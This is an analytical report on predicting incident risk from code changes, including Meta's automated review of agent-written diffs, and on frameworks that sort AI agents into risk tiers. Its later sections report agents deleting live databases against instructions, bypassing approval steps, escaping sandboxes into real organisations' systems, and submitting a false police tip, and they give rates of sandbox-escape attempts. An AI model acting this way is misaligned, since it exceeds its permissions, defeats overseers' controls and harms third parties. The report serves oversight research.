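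The Dutch bank ING sorts planned IT changes into risk tiers using rules set by people, which is how most organisations would have to start with agents. Its software gives each change a score from 0 to 100 and labels it low risk (up to 33), medium (34 to 59) or high (60 and above). The score depends on the number of services affected, the complexity of the deployment, the incident history, how critical the system is and how easily engineers could undo the change. *Learning from Change* (Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) compared these scores with a year of outcomes. About 2.4% of the 175,000 changes had caused a high-priority incident.

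In the final two months, which the researchers kept for testing, the rules had an area under the ROC curve of 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. Only 4% of the high-risk changes caused an incident. The rules were meant to reflect potential damage as well as likelihood, but a reviewer who saw "high risk" learned almost nothing about whether an incident would follow. The rules already used incident history, so including the right information isn't enough if nobody has fitted the weights to outcomes.

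Kapel and colleagues trained three models on the first months of data, and these reached areas under the curve of 0.61, 0.67 and 0.71. These results are better than those of the rules but still modest, and precision stayed between 2% and 5%. The researchers put more emphasis on "weighted recall", which rose from 0.56 for the rules to 0.91 for the preferred model. By the formula they give, however, this measure is accuracy, and calling every change safe would score about 98%, or roughly 90% with the extra weight they describe for severe incidents. The improvement in the area under the curve is therefore the better evidence.

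In the bank's data, when Kapel and colleagues added measures of each team's past performance, such as its share of successful releases, precision rose from 2% to 4% but the area under the curve fell from 0.67 to 0.60. They could link only half of the changes to a team's product and dropped the rest from this analysis, so the results with and without these measures may not be comparable. A team is also a much broader unit than a file, so its average may not help much in predicting how its next change will turn out.

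### RADAR and changes written by AI agents

By 2026 Meta was using the score for the opposite purpose, to let safe changes through without a human reviewer, in a system called RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review). Meta did this because the volume of changes had grown. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of diffs per developer rose by 51% in a year, with AI agents responsible for more than 80% of the increase, while the share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell.

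Many of the diffs come from RACER, an AI agent that edits code. RACER works from "runbooks", which are prepared instructions for one kind of task, such as deleting unused code or repairing a broken test. Each runbook is in effect a separate deployment of the same agent, and RADAR treats it as a separate source with its own record. A diff from a runbook goes through these stages:

1. RADAR identifies what wrote the diff: a person, a fixed script, or an AI system working from a particular runbook.
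2. It checks the runbook's last 60 days. The runbook must have caused no incidents, had few diffs reverted (undone after going live) or rejected by people, and landed a minimum number of diffs. Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or that work on sensitive code.
3. It applies a daily cap, which ranges from 10 to 2,000 diffs per runbook.
4. Fixed rules exclude certain code, including open-source code and code that falls under financial reporting law.
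5. The Diff Risk Score must be low enough. Runbooks that Meta has put on an approved list because of their safety record need to be in the safest 50% of diffs. Other runbooks and AI bots need to be in the safest 20%.
6. A language model reads the diff and sorts each change into safe categories, such as formatting or added tests, or risky ones, such as a security weakness. It must find no sign of risk and give a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.
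7. The diff goes live after a delay, during which a person can still reject it.

A diff that fails a check goes to a human reviewer. Scripts that make the same mechanical edit every time can skip the score and the language model once someone has approved the script. Diffs by human authors face the strictest default cut-off, with only the safest 5% eligible to skip human review. The cut-off for an approved runbook is ten times as high. This difference is understandable because a runbook does one narrow job repeatedly and its past diffs resemble its next one, while an engineer may fix a typo one day and rewrite the login system the next.

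RADAR can treat identical code changes from two runbooks differently if one runbook has a history of reverts, even when the model behind both is equally capable. The difference reflects what happened when Meta used the model for each task.

A clean record is stronger evidence the longer it is. If a runbook causes incidents at the 0.17% rate of the 2023 data, it has an 84% chance of causing none in 100 diffs and an 18% chance of causing none in 1,000. A runbook with ten times that rate also has an 18% chance of causing none in 100. Adams and colleagues don't give the minimum number of diffs, so the "no incidents" condition could be a strict test or a very weak one. Reverts and rejections are probably more useful for spotting a bad runbook early, because they happen more often.

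A percentile cut-off has a different weakness, which is that it only measures how safe a diff is relative to other diffs. If AI agents made every diff at Meta twice as dangerous, half of the diffs would still be in the safest 50%.

### What RADAR's results prove

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 diffs by the time of the paper and landed 331,720 of them. The diffs it landed were reverted one third as often as other diffs and caused incidents one fiftieth as often. Experts examined each incident and concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them.

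The comparison with other diffs is weak evidence about the review itself, because RADAR handles only diffs that already looked safe. In the 2023 test data, the half of diffs that the fine-tuned model ranked safest caused about 35 SEVs and the other half about 270, a gap of nearly eight to one from ranking alone. RADAR narrows the group further, to sources with clean records and to edits, such as reformatting, that are very unlikely to break anything. This selection could produce a fiftyfold gap even if the automated review never caught a mistake.

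The difference between the two rates fits this explanation. Engineers reverted RADAR's diffs a third as often as other diffs, so a fair number still had something wrong. But RADAR's diffs caused incidents only a fiftieth as often, which suggests that their faults were in places where they mattered little. This is a guess, because some reverts are only precautions, as Adams and colleagues note.

The paper gives only ratios, not the underlying rates. If other diffs caused incidents at the 2023 rate of 0.17%, one fiftieth of that would be about one incident per 29,000 diffs, or some 18 incidents among all the reviewed diffs. The researchers divided by all the diffs that RADAR reviewed, but it landed only 62% of them. If they counted only incidents from landed diffs, the rate per landed diff would still be very low, but closer to one thirtieth of the rate for other diffs.

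We also can't tell which checks produced the results. The record, the fixed rules, the score and the language model all act on the same diffs, and Adams and colleagues don't report what happens when they remove one. One organisation within Meta set its cut-off so loosely that bots effectively bypass the Diff Risk Score and rely on the language model instead. Its diffs are not evidence that the score works, but they may be included in the same totals.

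Meta also loosened the cut-off from the safest 25% to the safest 50%, and Adams and colleagues conclude that safety did not decline. They compared the periods before and after the change without a statistical test, and they acknowledge that other parts of RADAR may have changed at the same time. Their revert and incident ratios combine all 535,290 diffs from both periods, so a rise in incidents after the change might not be visible. Judging whether the wider cut-off was safe requires the incident rate for diffs between the 25th and 50th percentiles, which are the ones the change let in.

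RADAR's results still show that a company can identify hundreds of thousands of changes, many of them written by AI, that rarely cause incidents. That may be enough for an organisation that only wants to know where it can save reviewers' time. To learn whether human review would have made these changes even safer, Meta could send a random sample of eligible changes to human reviewers.

### More review for the riskiest changes

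*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, reports a trial at Meta on the riskiest 5% of diffs. Over five weeks, the trial randomly assigned 15,794 of these diffs to ordinary review or a stricter process. The stricter process added a reviewer chosen for knowledge of the code and warned authors who tried to land a diff without approval. They could bypass the warning by giving a reason.

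The stricter process increased the share of diffs whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold by 9.56%. Authors abandoned 13% more diffs, reviewers wrote 6% more comments, and the time from publishing a diff to landing it rose by only 0.45%. Because assignment was random, the stricter process very likely caused these differences, but none of them is a difference in incidents. A lower score might mean that the author removed a danger, or only that the author changed something that affects the score. For example, splitting one large diff into two small ones could lower both scores without making the code any safer. If the 2023 precision of about 0.9% still held, each half of the trial would have contained about 70 incidents, enough to detect a halving of the incident rate. Counting incidents would have better tested whether the extra review works.

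An extra reviewer also needs to know where to look. Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026), in *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes*, tried to show this by highlighting the parts of a diff that most influenced the language model's score. They used the model's attention weights, which are numbers that control how strongly each piece of the input affects the output. Experts marked the lines responsible in a set of diffs that had caused outages. The two top-ranked blocks of code included at least one of those lines in 53.85% of cases, while covering 26.28% of the changed lines. Nearly all such percentages in the paper are multiples of 1/26, so the set may have had as few as 26 diffs.

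Engineers who tried the highlighting sent 48 negative responses and 7 positive ones. People with complaints are more likely to write, but the comments pointed to real faults. The tool highlighted test files and routine code, and it couldn't distinguish code that raised the score from code that lowered it. At a precision of around 1%, reviewers who get no usable reason for a warning will soon learn that the warnings are nearly always wrong. Agent tiers could have the same problem if a "high" rating doesn't indicate which action to watch.

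### Prime Video's model without a track record

Amazon's Prime Video also freezes code during live sport, and its engineers wanted to hold back only the risky changes. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that uses 28 measurements of the changed code, including its length, how deeply its conditions are nested, the number of lines added and the number of style violations. The model leaves out the code's author and history because data about individual developers raise privacy concerns and Prime Video often starts new projects that have no history.

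The data consist of 149 commits that caused an incident, according to Amazon's own investigations, and 2,831 that did not. The best model, a set of decision trees called XGBoost, had a precision of 0.926 and a recall of 0.788, which means it caught about 117 of the 149 risky commits with about nine false alarms. No other model in this section performed nearly as well.

The measurements of code structure were far more informative than the size of the change. Kurup and colleagues compared them by F1, a combined measure that is high only when precision and recall are both high. Structure alone scored 0.809, size alone 0.565, and all the measurements together 0.846. Leaving out size made no real difference. This contradicts much of the academic work, in which the number of added lines is the most consistent predictor. However, the structural measurements include the length of the file, so they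 partly reflect size too.

Kurup and colleagues also gave the diffs to two general language models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5, and asked them to judge the risk directly. Their F1 ranged from 0.153 to 0.261. With a few examples, Sonnet 4.5 found almost as many risky commits as XGBoost, with a recall of 0.779, but it also flagged more than 600 safe ones. Newer models may do better, but Meta's results suggest that these two did poorly because they were not trained on outcomes, since Meta's language model beat the regression only after fine-tuning.

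There are good reasons to doubt that XGBoost would do as well in use. The researchers tested it by ten-fold cross-validation, which can inflate results as it did in the academic studies, and each test part contained only about 15 risky commits. The risky commits came from about 100 code reviews in 40 packages, and measurements such as file length and number of classes could help the model match a file to one in its training data. Logistic regression, which is much worse at memorising, had an F1 of only 0.145 with the same measurements, but this gap doesn't prove that XGBoost memorised files, because decision trees can also find real patterns that a regression misses. Kurup and colleagues plan a test on later commits, which would help to settle the question, and a trial in which the model scores live changes without affecting them.

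Prime Video's base rate of 5% also raises its precision. At Meta's base rate of 0.17%, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 29%.

### Record and ability

None of these scores measures what the author of a change is able to do, even though a senior engineer at Meta or a capable AI agent could probably write a diff that took down the whole site. The Diff Risk Score uses the content of the diff and what happened after similar ones. RADAR adds the record of the source. Prime Video's model uses no information about the author. People assigned risk by judgement in two cases, ING's rules and the folders that Meta's experts chose. One performed close to chance, and the other clearly worse than a fitted model.

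This favours track record over judgement for predicting ordinary incidents, but judgement is still needed. A record is only informative about events common enough to appear in it, so 60 days without incidents can't rule out a disaster that happens once in ten years. A record can also be out of date. If a company replaces the model behind a runbook and keeps the old record, it is judging the new model by the old one's performance. And a new agent has no record, so someone has to choose its first tier on other grounds.

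## How AI agents are sorted into risk tiers

An organisation choosing a new agent's first tier has to look at both the agent and where it will work. Suppose a retailer builds an agent that reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and pays refunds from the company's account. Staff see only the cases the agent passes on to them. Someone choosing this agent's tier could rate four different things.

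| What the assessor rates | The refund agent | What would change the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Model capability | Whether the model could, for instance, find a way round a payment limit | A new model |
| Permissions | It can read orders and pay out money | A new tool or a higher payment limit |
| Autonomy | It pays routine refunds without asking anyone | A rule that staff approve each payment |
| Consequences in the setting | What the retailer or its customers lose if it pays wrongly | A move to a business with larger refunds |

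Most tier schemes for agents leave out the model, but the word "capability" obscures this. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), uses "action-space" for what an agent's tools and permissions let it do, and gives "capabilities" as another name for it. A "capability-based" scheme of this kind can put a weak model with broad permissions in a higher tier than a strong model with narrow ones.

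IMDA also lists factors that make an incident worse, including sensitive data, actions that are hard to undo, and a setting that tolerates few errors. It separately lists factors that make an incident more likely, including autonomy, complicated tasks, and systems in which several agents interact. Access to outside systems is on both lists, because an agent can leak data to them and attackers can plant instructions in them.

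### Five levels of autonomy

Feng and colleagues define an agent's autonomy by the role it leaves to the user, who may be a person or another agent.

| Level | User's role | The refund agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | A clerk handles each case and asks the agent for help, such as a summary of the order |
| 2 | Collaborator | The clerk and the agent share the work, and the clerk can take over at any time |
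| 3 | Consultant | The agent runs each case and asks for advice, and the clerk can request changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts the clerk only when it is stuck or needs a signature |
| 5 | Observer | The clerk can read the log and switch the agent off, but nothing else |

A higher level isn't always riskier in practice. Feng and colleagues compare two agents that could earn their own revenue, one unaided and the other after a single approval from the user. If the user readily approves, the risks are similar.

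Under one proposal, an outside body could certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run, given its model, tools and environment. Adding a new tool would invalidate the certificate. To find an agent's level, testers would run it on a set of tasks without help and then add human involvement, one level at a time, until it succeeded. This "assisted evaluation" is still only a proposal. Its weakness as a measure of risk is that an incompetent agent, which needs a lot of help to pass, would get a low autonomy level even if its owner planned to let it run unsupervised.

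A single level may also describe an agent poorly. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares the five levels with a four-level scale from the OECD, which runs from systems that only make recommendations to systems that act without human involvement. A refund agent that pays up to $200 on its own but needs a signature for anything larger is at two different points on that scale.

One way to avoid this problem is to assign tiers to tasks. In a case study published by IMDA, the automation company Dayos rated each type of IT support ticket on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review every step. About 60% of tickets, such as password resets, went into the low tier, where Dayos's agent resolves them and a reviewer audits a sample afterwards. Another 30% went into the medium tier, where an engineer must approve the agent's fix. The agent is not allowed to handle the remaining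 10%, which include security changes. The case study reports savings of $121,000 a year in software licences but no error rates for the tiers.

### Singapore's capability approach

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, starts from what an agent can do with its tools. Khoo, Foo and Lee, in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, describe its Agentic Risk and Capability framework, which works in four steps:

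1. Developers identify which of 13 capabilities the agent has. Examples are planning, business transactions, internet access and running code.
2. They look up the risks that a shared register links to those capabilities, and to the agent's components and design.
3. They rate each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and from 1 to 5 for likelihood.
4. They keep the risks that reach the organisation's threshold on both scales, and adopt the controls that the register recommends for them.

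Khoo and colleagues prefer to analyze agents by capability rather than by tool because four different search tools may do the same job, while one connector to the code-hosting site GitHub can let an agent both read and change a program. People without technical training can also understand "makes payments" more easily than a tool's name. But most of these capabilities depend on permissions. If the retailer removed the refund agent's access to the payment system, the agent would lose the "business transactions" capability even though its model had not changed.

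The result is a list of controls instead of a single tier, although it has much the same purpose. In one of the paper's two invented examples, a research agent has 38 possible risks, of which 10 reach the thresholds of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. In the other, an agent that builds web apps for people who can't program has 48 possible risks, of which 25 reach a threshold of 3 for both. The second agent has more capabilities, but its owner is also more cautious and uses a lower likelihood threshold, so the counts of 10 and 25 don't show how much riskier it is.

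The likelihood ratings are the weakest part because they can rest on a single known case, which shows that an event is possible but not how often it happens. Khoo and colleagues rate the likelihood of the app builder deleting database files at 4 out of 5 because a similar product had already done so, even though they describe such failures as relatively rare and hard to reproduce.

### Two scoring rules and one refund agent

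Other schemes turn the ratings into a single tier. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) has assessors score twelve dimensions from 1 to 3.

| Dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | A person can intervene | No real-time oversight |
| Decision scope | One task | One business function | The whole organisation |
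| Temporal coupling | Separate actions | Chained steps | Continuous feedback loops |
| Action authority | Reads or advises | Creates or changes content | Full power to carry out transactions |
| System reach | One internal system | Several internal systems | Other domains or outside systems |
| Blast radius | One user | A team or department | The organisation or the public |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Long-term memory |
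| Reversibility | Full | Partial | None, or knock-on effects |
| Control authority | Works alone | Supervises other agents | Runs fleets of agents |
| Data sensitivity | Public | Internal or confidential | Regulated or most valuable |
| Aggregation risk | None | Limited | Combines data across sessions or by inference |
| Data egress paths | Restricted outputs | Several controlled outputs | Several tools or outside routes |

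An agent is high risk if any dimension scores 3 or if its user is only an observer on Feng and colleagues' scale. It is medium risk if its highest score is 2 or its average is at least 1.5, and low risk if every score is 1 and the average is below 1.5. The average never separates low from medium, although Liu and colleagues say it helps to do so. An agent with all 1s averages exactly 1, and an agent with a single 2 is already medium. The highest score therefore determines the tier, except that an observer user makes the agent high risk and autonomy can lift borderline cases to medium.

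*Recursive Governance* instead uses the weighted score that put the earlier legal assistant in its lowest-risk tier:

*R* = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tool access

Impact runs from 1, for an agent that only looks up information, to 10, for one that controls a trading or credit system without human confirmation. Autonomy runs from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. At 3, a person reads the logs once a day, and at 4, people see only exceptions. Each tool adds points for what it can do: 0.5 for reading internal data, 1 for reading outside data, 2.5 for making reversible changes, and 5 for making irreversible ones. Tools can add at most 20 points in total. A score of 28.5 or more means high risk, and a score from 15.2 up to 28.5 means medium risk.

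The refund agent's autonomy is 4, because staff see only the exceptions. Suppose its impact is also 4, because each refund is small. It has four tools whose effects nobody can undo: paying a card, paying a bank account, issuing a gift card and cancelling an order. These give it the full 20 points for tool access. Its score is 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 20 = 17.6, which puts it in the medium tier. Any impact value from 3 to 8 would give the same tier.

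Under TrustX ARC, the same agent is high risk because it has full authority to carry out transactions and so scores 3 for action authority. It would be in the high tier even if it scored 1 on every other dimension, for an average of only 1.17. TrustX ARC's controls for that tier include validation by an outside party and possibly approval by the board.

The two rules disagree because their designers worried about opposite mistakes. Liu and colleagues wanted to prevent harmless properties from hiding a dangerous one, while the formula in *Recursive Governance* is meant to prevent harmless properties from adding up to a high score. A simpler formula, without weights or a limit on tool points, would have given the earlier read-only agent with 60 tools a score of 32 instead of 9.2.

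The rules also treat safeguards differently. If the retailer required a clerk to approve every refund, the agent's autonomy would fall to 1 and its *Recursive Governance* score to 10.4, which is low risk. Under TrustX ARC, the agent would stay in the high tier however well the approvals worked, because it would still score 3 for action authority.

*Recursive Governance* would score the refund agent at only 12.0, which is low risk, if it had one payment tool and two internal lookups, although it could still send the same money to the same people. Adding 28 more internal lookups would bring the score back up to 17.6. The paper's proof that the number of tools can't raise an agent's tier works only if impact and autonomy contribute little to the score. The highest possible score at an autonomy of 3 is 26, so an agent with direct control of a trading system can't be rated high risk if someone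 reads its logs once a day, even though it could lose a great deal of money between readings.

A third method, from the Cloud Security Alliance's *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025), multiplies ratings for criticality, autonomy, permission and impact to get a risk score. Its example scores range from 1 for a simple writing assistant to 48 for an agent that can change access rules in a live system. Halving any rating halves the score, so safeguards lower the score more under this method than under the others. A low rating can also offset a severe one, which Liu and colleagues wanted to prevent.

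None of the three formulas includes exposure, so a refund agent that handles 50 cases a year gets the same score as an otherwise identical one that handles 50,000.

### How the top tier fills up

Liu and colleagues justify their rule by arguing that "no amount of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk property". One of their examples is an agent that gives advice using regulated data, such as medical records. Its average score is 1.42, but it scores 3 for data sensitivity, so it goes into the high tier. The rule makes sense for severe harms, since working alone and having no long-term memory don't make an agent that can leak medical records any safer.

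Scoring agents on twelve dimensions makes it hard to keep the high-risk tier small, because a 3 on any dimension puts an agent in it. If each dimension has an independent 10% chance of a 3, 72% of agents are high risk, since only 0.9¹², or 28%, score below 3 on all twelve. If each dimension also has a 20% chance of a 2 and a 70% chance of a 1, only 1.4% of agents are low risk. For just 10% of agents to be high risk, the chance of a 3 on each dimension would have to be below 1%.

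Real scores are correlated. An agent with broad access to a company's systems is also likely to handle sensitive data, so the 3s tend to go to the same agents, and the high tier is smaller than it would be if scores were independent. If the same tenth of agents received all the 3s, the high tier would contain only that tenth. In most organisations, the high tier would probably contain between 10% and 72% of agents. An organisation could find its exact share by scoring the agents it already has.

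Liu and colleagues illustrated the method by scoring seven typical kinds of agent, of which four came out as high risk and three as medium. A tool that only suggests code as a programmer types was rated medium, although the paper's table of coding assistants lists the expected tier for this kind of tool as low. The tool scored 2 for remembering the current session and 2 for having access to confidential code.

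Their payment agent was also rated medium, but only because they gave it a 1 for action authority, the score for an agent that reads or advises. They describe it as carrying out purchases and payments, so a 3 would fit better and would put five of the seven agents in the high tier. Under this rule, a single doubtful score can determine how much oversight an agent gets.

TrustX ARC gives a system of several agents the highest tier of any agent in it, so such systems are even more likely than single agents to be rated high risk. If 30% of single agents were high risk, 83% of systems with five randomly chosen agents would be too.

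A crowded tier leaves reviewers less time for each agent and limits how well the tier can predict incidents. In the earlier example with 10,000 deployments, the high tier contained 10% of deployments and had six times the average incident rate. A tier with 72% of agents could have at most 1.4 times the average rate, even if every incident came from it.

### Who chooses the weights and cut-offs

None of these weights comes from incident data. In *Recursive Governance*, the designers chose the 0.6 and 0.4 weights, the points for each tool, and the cut-offs, which are 40% and 75% of the maximum score of 38. The weights are also misleading because, before weighting, impact times autonomy can reach 50 and tool access only 20. The first part therefore supplies up to 30 of the 38 points, or 79% rather than 60%. If the weights were 0.8 and 0.2, with the cut-offs still at 40% and 75% of the maximum,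 the refund agent would fall from medium to low risk.

TrustX ARC has no explicit weights, but it treats a 3 on any dimension as equally serious, which is also a judgement. Long-term memory alone therefore puts an agent in the same tier as one that can make irreversible payments. Khoo and colleagues let each organisation choose its own thresholds, which suits differences in risk tolerance but makes results hard to compare between organisations.

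A company can choose a cut-off based on its staffing, such as closely watching the riskiest 10% of its agents because it has enough reviewers for 10%. Meta does something similar when it chooses how many code changes to hold back. But a weight in a likelihood score is a claim about what causes incidents, and it can be wrong. ING's hand-set scores for IT changes used such weights and ranked risky changes barely better than chance.

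*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports the outcome of a 2025 expert meeting held by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative on tiers for advanced AI models. The paper defines tiers by expected harm, ideally with numbers attached to each, such as a 1% chance of a serious harm. Where nobody can estimate such numbers, it recommends tiers based on detailed scenarios, or tiers based only on capability if scenarios fail too.

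Capability tests are popular because they are fairly easy to run. Caputo and colleagues point out that a test result is only a lower bound on what a model can do, and that it doesn't account for the people who might misuse the model or the defences they would face. Whether a capability leads to incidents needs separate evidence. Caputo and colleagues also recommend a safety margin around each cut-off, with wider margins in the higher tiers, so that a measurement error doesn't put a dangerous system in too low a tier.

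Caputo and colleagues argue that governments and the public should decide how much risk is acceptable, because AI companies have a commercial reason to set loose limits. The same conflict of interest can arise inside a company. In *Recursive Governance*, the business unit that owns an agent sets the agent's impact score, although the chief risk officer or a delegate must countersign it.

### The evidence behind the tiers

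| Source | Support for the scheme | Limits its authors acknowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Dimensions drawn from established standards, and seven illustrative profiles | Assessors may score differently, and a score is a snapshot |
| *Recursive Governance* | A simulation with 17 invented agents | The limit on tool points needs adjusting to real data |
| Khoo and colleagues | Two invented agents, and a real case or study behind each risk in the register | Testing the risks and controls is future work |
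| *Trustworthy Agentic AI* | A review of published research | The severity ratings are illustrative, and nobody has tested the wider framework |
| IMDA | Feedback from more than 60 companies, and case studies | The framework will need continual updating |

No source in the table compares tiers with later incidents. In the *Recursive Governance* simulation, the researchers made one agent fail and confirmed that their software blocked the six agents that depended on it. They had already assigned the tiers, and no result could have shown that a tier was wrong. The paper's list of open problems doesn't include the tier weights.

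A scheme should at least give similar results when different people use it. None of the five sources measures this, but *AgentStripes* (2026) does for a related rating, of AI agents' maturity. Two panels rated 30 code repositories and gave 27 of them the same level. The kappa statistic, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.79. With so few repositories, the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.52 to 1.00.

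Much of this agreement may come from giving both panels the same dossier of evidence. When panels decided whether they could rate an item at all, kappa was 0.79 with the same dossier and 0.57 with different ones. For the capabilities that serve as gates in the rating, kappa fell from 0.81 to 0.29. Two assessors in a company would often gather their own evidence, so their tiers could differ more than the headline figure suggests, and even the tiers they agree on could be wrong.

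Researchers can check risk estimates against outcomes, at least on a small scale. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that ran commands in a sandbox. They wanted to predict how often it would break a safety policy if a new gate refused risky commands and let it try again. A log of 7,200 earlier runs wasn't enough, because it didn't show what the agent would do after a refusal, so they restarted the blocked runs from saved copies of the sandbox. For the two gates they tested, the predicted rates of harm were within 0.015 of those in live runs and led to the same decisions. They predicted the effect of changing one agent, so the result doesn't validate any tier scheme. However, the designers of a tier scheme could also count policy violations in a sandbox and see whether high-tier agents commit more of them.

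## Whether capability implies incidents: the argument and the records

The designers of these tier schemes chose what to score without using incident data, so the schemes depend on an argument instead. Few designers spell it out, but it has four steps:

1. An agent can only do harm that its capabilities and permissions allow.
2. Greater capabilities and wider permissions therefore make the worst case worse.
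3. They also make incidents more frequent.
4. Tiers built on capabilities and permissions therefore predict incidents.

The argument draws a conclusion about how often incidents happen from a premise about what could happen. Because the premise is hard to deny, it is easy to accept the conclusion without checking it.

### Permissions on paper and in practice

An agent with no access to a database can't delete it, as long as "access" means everything the deployment actually lets the agent do. But assessors usually work from a list of what the agent is supposed to be able to do, and in several well-known incidents that list was wrong. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe three of these incidents in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, based on public repositories that summarise press reports.

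In July 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted a founder's live database. The founder had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing, but the freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had permission to delete the data. In December 2025 Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours when it deleted an environment to rebuild it while fixing a bug. Changes to live systems normally needed approval from two people, but Kiro had inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it skip that step. In 2026 a coding agent working for the company PocketOS deleted the live database and its backups in about nine seconds. It used an access key issued for managing web domains, but the key also allowed it to delete live data.

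Replit's agent was described as unable to change anything, Kiro as needing two approvals, and PocketOS's agent as having a key for web domains. An assessor who scored those descriptions would have rated all three agents too low.

A capable agent may also expand its own permissions. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the models then reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets.

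A system can cause harm without taking any harmful action itself if, like the legal assistant in the earlier example, it produces text that someone believes and acts on. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists 36 cases in which a person acted on a system's output, and in 31 of them somebody suffered actual harm.

A defender of the argument can answer these cases by widening the definition of permissions to include whatever the access keys actually allow, whatever a skilled model could gain by breaking out of its environment, and whatever readers can do with the output. This makes the claim true, but an assessor then has to test the environment to check it, because a questionnaire about the agent's tools is not enough.

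### How bad it can get

A new ability or permission only adds to the things an agent could do, so the worst of them can get worse or stay the same, but it can't get milder. Often it stays the same, as when a refund agent gets 28 more lookup tools and can still lose only the money in the company's account. Anthropic uses similar reasoning in its April 2026 risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, where it considers how a model "with access to powerful affordances" could tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions.

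The 2026 break-ins during cybersecurity tests support this step. Anthropic had told Claude models that they had no internet access and asked them to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The machines were online because of a misunderstanding with the outside partner that built the tests. Three models entered the real systems of three organisations. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, and then got into a security company's infrastructure. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

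A much weaker model could not have done this. Anthropic describes the techniques in the first three cases as basic, so the ability to stay on task may have mattered as much as hacking skill. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and a model that lost track of its task after an hour would not have got far. But capability wasn't sufficient. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

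A model needs very little capability to cause an incident. On 18 July 2026, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages in an automated test. One page, about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, had a form for sending tips to the police. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model submitted a tip saying it might have seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, enter personal data or buy anything, but not to submit forms. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports another case from the same disclosure, in which a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before the last step.

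The tip ended up as spam and the police did not investigate it, so it was closer to a near miss than to an incident. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page lists it anyway, with "epistemic integrity" among the things harmed. Detectives could have followed the tip to an innocent person, but even that would hardly have been as bad as a break-in at a security company. The two cases fit the claim about the worst case well, but they don't show which kind of event is more common.

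### Whether incidents become more frequent

The claim that more capable agents cause incidents more often is the weakest part of the argument. It is plausible because people give capable agents longer jobs and more tools, and every extra action can go wrong. But capability also prevents mistakes. For example, an agent that can tell a test database from a live one is less likely to delete the wrong one.

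Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, offers a model that separates these effects. It treats a run as a series of attempts. At each attempt the agent may finish the task within its approved limits (probability *s*), stop safely or ask for help (*g*), or cause an effect outside those limits (*e*). Otherwise it tries again. If the probabilities stay constant and the agent can try as often as it likes, then:

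chance that the run ends outside the limits = *e* / (*s* + *g* + *e*)

A hypothetical agent with *e* = 1%, *g* = 0 and *s* = 10% ends up outside its limits in 1 of 11 runs, or 9%. A more skilled agent with the same *e* and *g* but an *s* of 40% does so in 1 of 41 runs, or 2.4%. Both are equally likely to go outside their limits on any single attempt, but the more skilled agent finishes sooner and so has fewer chances to do so.

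This advantage disappears if the agent's owner gives it harder work and *s* falls back to 10%. If the task is impossible, *s* is zero, and an agent that never stops will eventually go outside its limits. The difficulty of the task relative to the agent's skill may therefore matter more than the skill itself.

Bouke's audit of 22 reported cases of agents exceeding their limits contains some evidence for this. In at least six, the agent could not have completed its task within the limits. The strongest figures come from OpenAI's Hugging Face case, in which agents in separate runs shared findings on an improvised message board. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. A never-solved task was therefore 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one: (0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700). The ratio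 per attempt was probably lower, because agents likely made more attempts at the tasks they couldn't solve.

The probability *e* equals *a* × *b*, where *a* is the chance that the agent tries something outside its limits and *b* is the chance that the environment lets the attempt succeed. Permissions mainly affect *b*, and here the defender has good evidence. Bouke cites a study in which violations occurred in up to 85% of runs when the models had tools and in none when they could only write text. Removing permissions that an agent doesn't need will prevent some incidents, whatever the model.

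Capability mainly affects *s* and *a*, and it could raise or lower *a*. After the break-ins, Anthropic tested eight models in two simulations of such situations. In one, the model could complete a hacking exercise only by going beyond the exercise's stated scope. In the other, it could complete ordinary coding work only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

| Model | Took a severely harmful action | Tried to leave its sandbox |
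|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
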